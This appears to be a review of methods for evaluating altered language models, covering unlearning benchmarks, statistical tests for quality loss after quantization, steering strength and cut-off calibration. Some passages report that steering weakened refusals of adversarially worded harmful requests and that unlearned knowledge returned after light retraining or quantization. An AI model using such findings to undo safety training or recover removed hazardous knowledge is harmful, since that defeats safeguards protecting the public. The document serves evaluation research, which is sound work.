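*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports that unlearning scores depended heavily on the position of the right answers. The unlearned models often wrote nearly identical gibberish whatever the question, with a strong lean towards option A. When the right answers were mostly at A, the test counted this lean as knowledge. Moving the right answers to D raised one method's unlearning score from 76.0 to 100, although the model had not changed. A perfect unlearning score is suspicious because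 a model that merely lacked the knowledge would still guess right about a quarter of the time.

Free-text scores can mislead in the same direction. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes replies that become incomprehensible while the forgetting metrics fall almost to zero, which looks like success. A tester has to read some replies, or have a judge grade them, before treating a low forget score as a good result.

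Comparing the drop on the forget set with the drop on the retain set also helps to tell damage from intended forgetting. Fan and colleagues quantized two unlearned models to four bits and asked them questions about books. The RMU model's score fell from 24.4 to 8.2 on the forget set, but it also fell from 59.6 to 25.8 on the retain set, which suggests general damage rather than better forgetting. The NPO model's score on the forget set rose from 2.1 to 30.3. Much of the knowledge that NPO seemed to have removed must still have been in the weights, because rounding them cannot add the contents of a book.

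Retraining can also bring back knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) discusses an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which RMU lowered accuracy on the biology part of WMDP from 64.4 to 29.9 percent. Training the unlearned model on just five samples from the retain set raised accuracy to 62.4 percent. Five samples can hardly have taught the model so many answers, so RMU had probably made the knowledge hard to reach without erasing it.

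Feng and colleagues warn, however, that this kind of test can teach the model. They trained Phi-1.5, a small model, on multiple-choice questions about some of the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. The model came out before the benchmark existed, so it can't have seen the authors. Its accuracy still rose on held-out questions about invented authors, which suggests that the questions contain patterns that help a model guess. An improvement after retraining is therefore weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. A tester can estimate how much of the improvement comes from such patterns by giving the same training to a model that never had the knowledge.

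Feng and colleagues also found that models recovered with fewer samples when the retraining data had the same format as the unlearning data. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) tests for this dependence on format with a benchmark about 200 well-known people, which covers the same knowledge in fill-in-the-blank and multiple-choice questions. A model that fails in only one format has probably lost the ability to answer in that format rather than the knowledge itself.

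*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) finds that a model can often infer a deleted fact from related ones. For example, a model that can no longer directly recall the country where a scientist was born may still be able to name the city. If it can work out the country from the city, unlearning has not achieved much, but removing the city as well would damage knowledge that the experimenter wanted to keep. Before testing, the experimenter has to decide which related facts the model may lose, because otherwise any result could count as success.

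Some methods aim to make the model unwilling to answer, while leaving the knowledge in place, by training it to decline questions about the forget set. On the multiple-choice version of WMDP, these methods generally seem to forget less than RMU or NPO. With one of them, direct preference optimization, the model's free replies implied the right answer 24 percent of the time, while its IFEval and GSM8K scores stayed close to the original's. Unwillingness may be the best of the three outcomes for someone who only needs the model to withhold answers in ordinary use, but it offers less protection against anyone who can force an answer.

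The choice of baseline also matters. Benchmarks such as TOFU first train a model on new facts and then test whether a method can remove them. Fan and colleagues found that this training alone lowered IFEval scores substantially. A tester who compares the unlearned model with the model from before this training will blame unlearning for damage the training caused.

Fan and colleagues also describe OpenUnlearning, a shared platform from Dorna and colleagues for stress-testing both metrics and methods, mainly on TOFU. The results above show why the metrics need testing, since a forgetting metric is of little use if it gives a model that outputs gibberish a better score than a fluent model that lacks the knowledge.

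### Safety changes behind steady general scores

An intervention can leave general ability intact but unintentionally change other behaviour. Goyal and Daumé steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They measured general ability with MMLU, GSM8K and perplexity, then tested whether the models still refused harmful requests, both plain and adversarially worded.

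With one steering method on Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU accuracy fell by one percentage point and GSM8K accuracy rose by two. The safety score fell from 0.97 to 0.94 on plainly worded harmful requests and from 0.55 to 0.30 on adversarially worded ones. The other methods also weakened safety on adversarially worded requests, even though Goyal and Daumé had designed the steering to preserve refusals of harmful requests. A tester who ran only the general tests would have approved most of these models.

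One of their models did break down. Steering Qwen-2.5-7B with a vector trained to imitate compliant replies lowered its accuracy from 62 to 33 percent on MMLU and from 19 to 2 percent on GSM8K, and raised its perplexity from about 4 to 16. Yet its safety score on plainly worded harmful requests rose from 0.88 to 0.93, probably because a model that can't write properly can't give useful harmful advice either.

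How gibberish affects a safety result depends on the scoring rule. Goyal and Daumé used a harmful-content classifier, which will usually label gibberish as safe. They also measured how often a model's replies contained no refusal phrase, which counts gibberish as compliance. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, avoid both errors by having a judge sort replies into safe, unsafe and incomprehensible. The same three groups would suit any experiment in which a model might be either unwilling or broken.

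Li and colleagues steered six models towards traits with no obvious connection to refusal, such as openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait and the model, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe reply rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. The trait's meaning was a poor predictor of whether the share rose or fell. The angle between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction (the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless requests) was a better one. In five of the six models, under one type of adversarial wording, that angle accounted for at least 85 percent of the variation between vectors.

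Li and Kasneci then removed a learned component from such vectors, which largely restored the models' safety and kept most of the intended steering effect. This suggests that the loss of safety was a side effect that could be separated from the new behaviour. An experimenter can compute the angle before generating any replies, but it doesn't replace testing refusals directly, since it predicted almost nothing in the smallest model.

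## Where to set the threshold and how many questions to ask

Every check produces a number, such as an answer mass of 0.85 or a drop of 1.5 percentage points on MMLU. To interpret it, a tester needs to know how much the number varies when nothing is wrong and how large a change would matter. Most cut-offs in common use were not designed to account for either.

### Cut-offs in use

| Cut-off | Applied to | Where it comes from |
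|---|---|---|
| Answer mass of 0.5 | One forced answer | Code and notes by wassname |
| Accuracy loss of 2 percent | A set of standard tests | A description of results by Dutta and colleagues |
| 5 percent of answers flipped | A set of standard tests | The same description |
| Coherence of 50 out of 100 | Each reply | Research on emergent misalignment |
| Coherence of 75 out of 100 | The average of many replies | Research on persona vectors |

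When the answer mass is below 0.5, the model is more likely to write something other than a permitted answer. wassname's code then warns that the format is broken and suggests rewording the instruction or adding spellings, so the cut-off is mainly a debugging aid. It can give the wrong result as a test for breakdown, because some healthy models fall below 0.5 on an awkward prompt, while a model that has dropped from 0.99 to 0.60 passes even though four in ten of its replies would now break the format.

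Dutta and colleagues wrote that compression usually changed accuracy by a negligible amount, 2 percent or less, while the share of flipped answers could be significant, at 5 percent or more. They didn't propose these figures as rules, but later work turned them into cut-offs to test them.

The coherence cut-off of 50 comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave much more widely. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) attributes the cut-off to Betley and colleagues and explains that it keeps gibberish from counting as harmful advice. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) also excludes replies below 50. The judge's instructions in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describe the same three scores as those of Heyman and Vandeputte,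 with 50 for a rambling reply. The instructions in *Semantic Containment* describe only 0 and 100, but the cut-off is still 50.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that its results hold whichever threshold it uses. This supports its findings on misalignment, but it doesn't establish that a model stops working at 50.

*Persona Dosing* (2026) takes its coherence floor of 75 from the original work on persona vectors and applies it to the average score. This floor is hard to compare with a filter that discards individual replies scoring below 50, because a model that averages 75 can still write many such replies.

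Whether a result passes a fixed cut-off also depends on the judge. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) had two models grade the same steered text for coherence and for the intended concept, then multiplied each model's two grades. The judges ranked the results similarly, with a correlation of 0.84, but one gave an average score of 0.22 and the other 0.40. With a cut-off of 0.3, a typical result would fail under the first judge and pass under the second.

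Nobody appears to have validated the cut-offs for answer mass or coherence on models known to be broken. The most careful study of the statistics partly tested the figures of 2 and 5 percent.

### Counting the answers that changed

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, start from the fact that both models answer the same questions. Suppose an original model gets 500 of 1,000 questions right. After an intervention, 30 of its right answers are wrong and 15 of its wrong answers are right:

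| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Altered right | 470 | 15 |
| Altered wrong | 30 | 485 |

Accuracy has fallen from 50 to 48.5 percent. Only the 45 questions on which the models differ can reveal whether one is better. If the intervention did no harm on average, each of the 45 was as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The exact one-sided McNemar test gives the chance of 30 or more heads in 45 tosses:

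$$p = \sum_{k=30}^{45} \binom{45}{k}\, \frac{1}{2^{45}} \approx 0.02$$

A loss this lopsided would therefore be unusual if the model were unharmed.

A tester who treats the two runs as independent samples would miss the 1.5-point loss, because the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 / 1000}$, or 2.2 percentage points. The paired standard error is about $\sqrt{45}/1000$, or 0.67 points. The independent formula gives too large an error because it allows for one model getting an easier set of questions, which can't happen when both models answer the same questions. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, for 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the independent formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired test.

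The one-sided test detects only losses, which suits quantization. Testing for improvements as well doubles the p-value, to about 0.04 in this example.

With several tests of skill, Kübler and colleagues offer three ways to reach one verdict. The pooled test adds up the newly wrong and newly right answers from every task and treats them as one large test, which works best when the damage is widespread. The max-drop test takes the task with the most significant loss and uses simulation to find how often chance would produce a loss that extreme somewhere. Fisher's method falls between them. It computes a p-value $p_i$ for each of the $T$ tasks and combines them as

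$$\chi^2 = -2\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_i$$

which follows a known distribution, chi-squared with $2T$ degrees of freedom, when nothing is wrong.

They flag a model if any of the three tests gives a p-value below 0.05. In theory this could raise the false alarm rate to 15 percent, though it stayed lower in their simulations. The tests can give different results. For a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with 8-bit weights, the pooled p-value was 0.21 but the max-drop p-value was 0.014, because on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, 17 answers became wrong and only four became right.

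### Noise between runs of the same model

The most useful part of the study for setting thresholds is a set of repeat runs that should have given the same scores. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on 25,282 questions from six tests, always taking the most probable token. They then repeated the run in four ways: with the same command, with different software, on one graphics processor (GPU) instead of eight, and on an older type of GPU. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of the scores flipped.

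The cause is rounding. In 16-bit arithmetic, $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, and the order of additions depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests run together. The difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the replies diverge from there. Of the 331 flips in the plain rerun, 328 were in competition mathematics, where the model writes long solutions. The table compares two of these runs with three quantized versions. FP8 is an 8-bit number format.

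| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Newly wrong | Newly right | Flips | Accuracy change (points) | Pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same command again | 163 | 168 | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Older type of GPU | 327 | 363 | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| FP8 weights | 1,095 | 1,106 | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| FP8 cache and attention | 1,241 | 1,042 | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.000017 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

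The two FP8 versions flipped almost the same share of scores. With FP8 weights, the flips were evenly split between better and worse, so there was no loss to detect. With an FP8 cache, 54 percent of the 2,283 flips were for the worse, which is very unlikely to be chance.

The largest drop in the study was in a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B, which scored 17.7 percent where the original scored 57.2, but quantization probably wasn't the cause. When Kübler and colleagues spot-checked the same copy with different software, the loss was much less severe, which suggests a bug in the program that served the model. A p-value can show that a score has fallen, but not why, so rerunning a few questions with a second program is a quick check to make before blaming an intervention.

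The marking program can also change scores. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) reports that accuracy on GSM8K rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent when only the rule for extracting answers from one model's saved replies was changed.

Across 13 quantized or pruned copies of four models, the three statistical tests flagged eight. An accuracy cut-off of 2 points would have flagged two of those eight. A flip cut-off of 5 percent would have flagged five of them, plus four copies with no detectable loss. Both cut-offs flagged the 70B model that had collapsed. Almost any threshold will therefore detect a complete breakdown, and the statistical tests matter for damage that a reader could overlook.

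Kübler and colleagues say their tests can confidently detect losses as small as 0.3 points, but their example is weaker evidence than this suggests. The three p-values for the 70B model with an FP8 cache were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076, and with 13 copies tested, one or two such results could arise by chance.

### The dispute over flips

Kübler and colleagues object to using flips as evidence of degradation, because flips occur even when nothing has changed and there is no principled figure for how many a harmless change should cause. A harmless change should, however, produce as many newly wrong answers as newly right ones, on average. By that standard, a 5 percent rule wrongly rejects the version with FP8 weights.

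Dutta and colleagues asked a different question, whether a compressed model can replace the original without users noticing. For that purpose, one user's correct answer becoming wrong matters even if another user's answer improves. They also read the replies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model before and after quantization, which had changed its MMLU accuracy by less than 1 percent. The 4-bit version didn't follow an instruction to begin a story with a given sentence. When asked about a satellite that slows down, both the 8-bit and 4-bit versions gave wrong answers and justified them with wrong physics.

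These ten examples come from about 30 that showed similar problems, so they illustrate the harm but don't measure how common it is. Dutta and colleagues call flips only a warning of possible visible problems, and accept that accuracy may be enough when the benchmark closely matches the intended use. They found that 12 to 30 percent of answers flipped on GSM8K, but they had no reruns of the original model for comparison. Some of those flips may have been noise, since a plain rerun in the later study flipped 6.6 percent of the competition mathematics scores.

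The two positions are compatible if reruns serve as the baseline. Outside mathematics, a plain rerun flipped three scores out of about 20,000, while switching to FP8 weights flipped 1,400, or 6.9 percent. Quantization clearly changed the model's answers but did not make them worse on average. A company replacing a model that customers depend on may care that the answers changed. Someone who has steered a model expects changes and mostly needs to know whether the answers got worse on average.

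Singh collected public results for 1,707 pairs of original and compressed models, each on one test. In 145 pairs, both models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those pairs they got different questions right.

### A tolerated loss, fixed in advance

Almost any altered model will show no significant loss if the tester asks few enough questions. Suppose the tester asks 100, and six answers change from right to wrong while three change from wrong to right. The one-sided p-value is 0.25, so the difference is not significant. But the estimated loss is 3 percentage points with a standard error of 3, and the data are compatible with a true loss of nearly 8 points.

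The remedy is to decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable, and then test whether the data rule out a larger one. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing this margin on something practical, such as a service requirement or a known noise level, rather than a round number. In the example with 1,000 questions, the loss was 1.5 points with a standard error of 0.67. Adding 1.645 standard errors gives an upper limit of 2.6 points, so the model passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2. The loss is also statistically significant, but a real loss can still be small enough to accept.

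In a very large test, an effect can be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) has more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for this to happen, so it reports the tightest margin that the data support.

Studies rarely set a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had set a numerical margin in advance. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) sets a margin of 3 points on 542 programming tasks. The 4-bit version of a model with 3 billion parameters passed easily, but the 4-bit versions of models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters narrowly failed, with adjusted p-values of 0.051. *PRISM* (2026), which studies how to steer models that call software tools, found all its differences within 7 points, but labels the result exploratory because the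 margin was set after the outcomes were known.

The number of questions needed depends on the margin $m$ and on the share of scores that change, $f$. If the altered model is truly no worse, a test with a 5 percent risk of wrongly passing it has an 80 percent chance of success when

$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{f}}{m}\right)^2$$

Singh applied this formula to typical values of $f$ in compressed models, with a margin of 2 points:

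| Test | Scores that change | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.5% | 695 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 |

A margin of 1 point takes four times as many questions. Singh presents the table's numbers as enough to show equivalence, meaning that the altered model scores within 2 points of the original in either direction. They are too low for that, because the estimate must clear a limit on each side, which lowers the chance of success to 60 percent. Equivalence needs about 1.4 times as many questions, or roughly 3,000 for MMLU. The table's numbers are enough for the one-sided claim that the model is at most 2 points worse, which is usually what someone checking for damage wants to know. Steering may change more answers than compression does, so the tester should measure $f$ in a trial run.

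When a model samples its replies, asking each question several times can replace some of the extra questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, with independent samples and one answer per problem, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

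A tester who asks each question several times has to average the results for each question before running the test. If the tester reruns the same 100 questions ten times and treats the answers as 1,000 independent results, the p-value shrinks without any new evidence about other questions. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test on the averaged scores. It takes the difference between the two models' scores on each question, randomly flips the signs of these differences many times, and counts how often the average difference is at least as bad as the observed one.

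They also suggest dropping questions that never flip. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and removed the questions whose scores never changed. This almost halved the test but kept 86 to 89 percent of the flips in two quantized copies. The method is good for finding slight damage but could backfire when testing for breakdown, because the discarded questions include those a healthy model always gets right, and failing those is the clearest sign that something is wrong.

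### The same arithmetic for answer mass

Answer mass is a continuous number, so the tester subtracts the altered model's value from the original's on each question and averages the differences. If the differences on 40 questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of their average is $0.2/\sqrt{40}$, or about 0.03. An average drop of 0.10 is then about three standard errors and very probably real, while a drop of 0.04 could easily be noise. With 0.2 in place of $\sqrt{f}$, the formula above gives about 100 questions for a tolerated drop of 0.05 and 25 for a tolerated drop of 0.10.

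An average can hide a few complete failures, though. Suppose answer mass is unchanged on 38 questions and falls by 0.9 on the other two. The standard deviation is again about 0.2, and the average drop is 0.045, or 1.4 standard errors. In the permutation test, only the signs of the two large differences matter, and both come out as losses a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25. Two failures are little evidence about questions in general, but a tester should still look at the model's most likely outputs on those two. Recording the number of sharp drops along with the average would keep such failures from being overlooked.

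### Choosing a steering strength

Experimenters usually find a steering strength by trying several. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, work out what should happen as strength increases. Their theory covers ordinary steering vectors in a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the probability of each token $z$ to

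$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ measures how much more probable the token is in texts about the target concept than in the comparison texts. A token gains probability as long as its $M$ is above the current average. But steering keeps moving probability to tokens with a high $M$, so the average rises, and it eventually overtakes all but the highest.

As an example, suppose a sentence can end in "fine", "happy" or "ecstatic", with $M$ equal to 0, 2 and 3, and the experimenter steers towards joy:

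| Strength | fine | happy | ecstatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls as the strength increases. Around a strength of 2, the output is about joy and its wording can still vary, but by 5 it barely varies. Taimeskhanov and colleagues observed the same rise and fall in real models. They also proved that tokens unrelated to the concept peak at lower strengths than related ones, and that the peak depends on the prompt, so one strength won't suit every question.

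For weak steering, the increase in loss on ordinary text grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts the increase to about a quarter. For very strong steering, the loss levels off because the vector overwhelms everything else and the model's output no longer depends on the prompt. Tests on eleven models with up to several billion parameters agreed with both predictions.

This means that in a forced-format probe, answer mass (the probability of "true" or "false") can rise before it falls, so a slight increase doesn't prove that the model still works. It also means that a model at the other extreme, which ignores its prompt, will give the same log-ratio to every question. Asking pairs of questions with opposite answers will detect this.

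Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest strength at which the output still depends on the prompt and has not collapsed onto a few tokens. The experimenter then picks the strength below that limit that expresses the concept best while keeping the loss on ordinary text under a set maximum. Heyman and Vandeputte found the strengths for their matched comparisons by repeatedly halving the range from 0 to 10. They tested the midpoint, kept the lower half if coherence was below the target and the upper half otherwise, and continued until the range was narrower than 0.01. This method assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength increases, and noise in the judge's grades can send the search into the wrong half.

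*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses a simpler rule. For each practice question, it starts at a strength of 15 and lowers it by one until the reply stops repeating itself. It then uses the average of these strengths for the real test. A low percentile would be safer, because the average can be too strong for many questions. For example, if the limit is 14 for half the questions and 6 for the other half, the average of 10 will make half the replies repeat.

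Some signals may predict failure before anyone reads the text. Jafari and colleagues steered two Gemma-2 models towards nine concepts, such as anger and London, and had them write 30 tokens after "I think". A statistical model based on the steering strength, the entropy of the predictions and their distance from the tokens the vector favours accounted for 47 or 54 percent of the variation in quality, depending on the judge. Strength alone would predict part of this, so it isn't clear how much the other two contributed. Separately, the highest attention weight just after the steered layer had a correlation of about 0.7 with judged fluency.

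Braun looks for warning signs in the examples used to build the vector. Each pair of examples gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The average is about as long as the individual differences if they point in similar directions, and shorter if they don't, because they partly cancel. For example, two differences of length 1 at right angles have an average of length 0.71. A short average suggests the vector may steer unreliably. This is a different problem from breakdown, but an experimenter who raises the strength to compensate can cause breakdown as well.

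### Calibrating a cut-off

A tester can set a cut-off for a particular model and probe by running the probe on copies whose condition is known. Reruns of the original model show how much the result varies by chance. These reruns should include any differences expected in the real comparison, such as different software or GPU types. They are needed even with greedy decoding, since Kübler and colleagues used it and their results still varied between reruns.

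Random vectors of the same length as the steering vector show the effect of a disturbance of that size in an arbitrary direction. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) uses five, and its main results hardly depended on which five. *How Far Can You Steer?* uses 20 of each of three kinds: random vectors of equal length, vectors built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and vectors that disturb predictions on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence. All three left the target behaviour almost unchanged, while the real vectors shifted it by 0.124 on average. If answer mass falls under the real vector but not under random ones, the damage depends on the vector's direction, not just its length. Twenty vectors allow only a rough comparison, because even if the real vector does more damage than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05.

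The third group is copies the tester has broken on purpose, for example by quantizing to two bits, removing layers, adding noise to the weights or steering far too strongly. Kübler and colleagues checked their own method this way by limiting a reasoning model to 32,000 tokens of context instead of 128,000. This lowered its score by 7 points, and the test detected the loss. Some copies should be only slightly broken, because any probe will detect the most badly broken ones. The tester must also confirm the damage by reading long replies or running a skills test, since using answer mass to decide which copies are broken would make the calibration circular.

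With invented results, a calibration might look like this:

| Copies | Number | Drop in average answer mass | Drop above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rerun | 20 | −0.02 to 0.03 | 0 |
| Random vectors, long replies still sound | 20 | −0.03 to 0.06 | 1 |
| Deliberately broken | 20 | 0.01 to 0.93 | 14 |

A cut-off of 0.05 gives one false alarm in 40 and misses six broken copies in 20. The true miss rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percent, so 20 broken copies are a bare minimum. Lowering the cut-off to 0.03 might catch a few more but cause more false alarms. If the missed copies still write fluently but can't do arithmetic, no cut-off on answer mass will help, and the tester needs a different check.

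*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* sets its cut-off in a similar way, calling a model dangerous if more than 6 percent of its replies are misaligned. That is between the original model's noise level of about 1.4 percent and the level of about 8 percent at which misbehaviour becomes conspicuous. The cut-off was chosen using only calibration data, by leaving out one training run at a time and testing whether the cut-off still worked on that run.

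The final result should come from different questions than those used to choose a strength or a cut-off. Suppose an experimenter tries 14 strengths, as SteerScope does for many methods, and they are all equally good. If each average has an independent error of 0.03, chance will make the best-scoring strength look about 0.05 better than it is. Using the same questions for every strength makes the errors similar and reduces this effect, but doesn't remove it. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) divides its training examples for this reason, building a preliminary vector from 180 and choosing the strength on the other 120, so that the test questions play no part in either step. Writing and running another 100 true-or-false questions for a forced-format probe takes only a few minutes.
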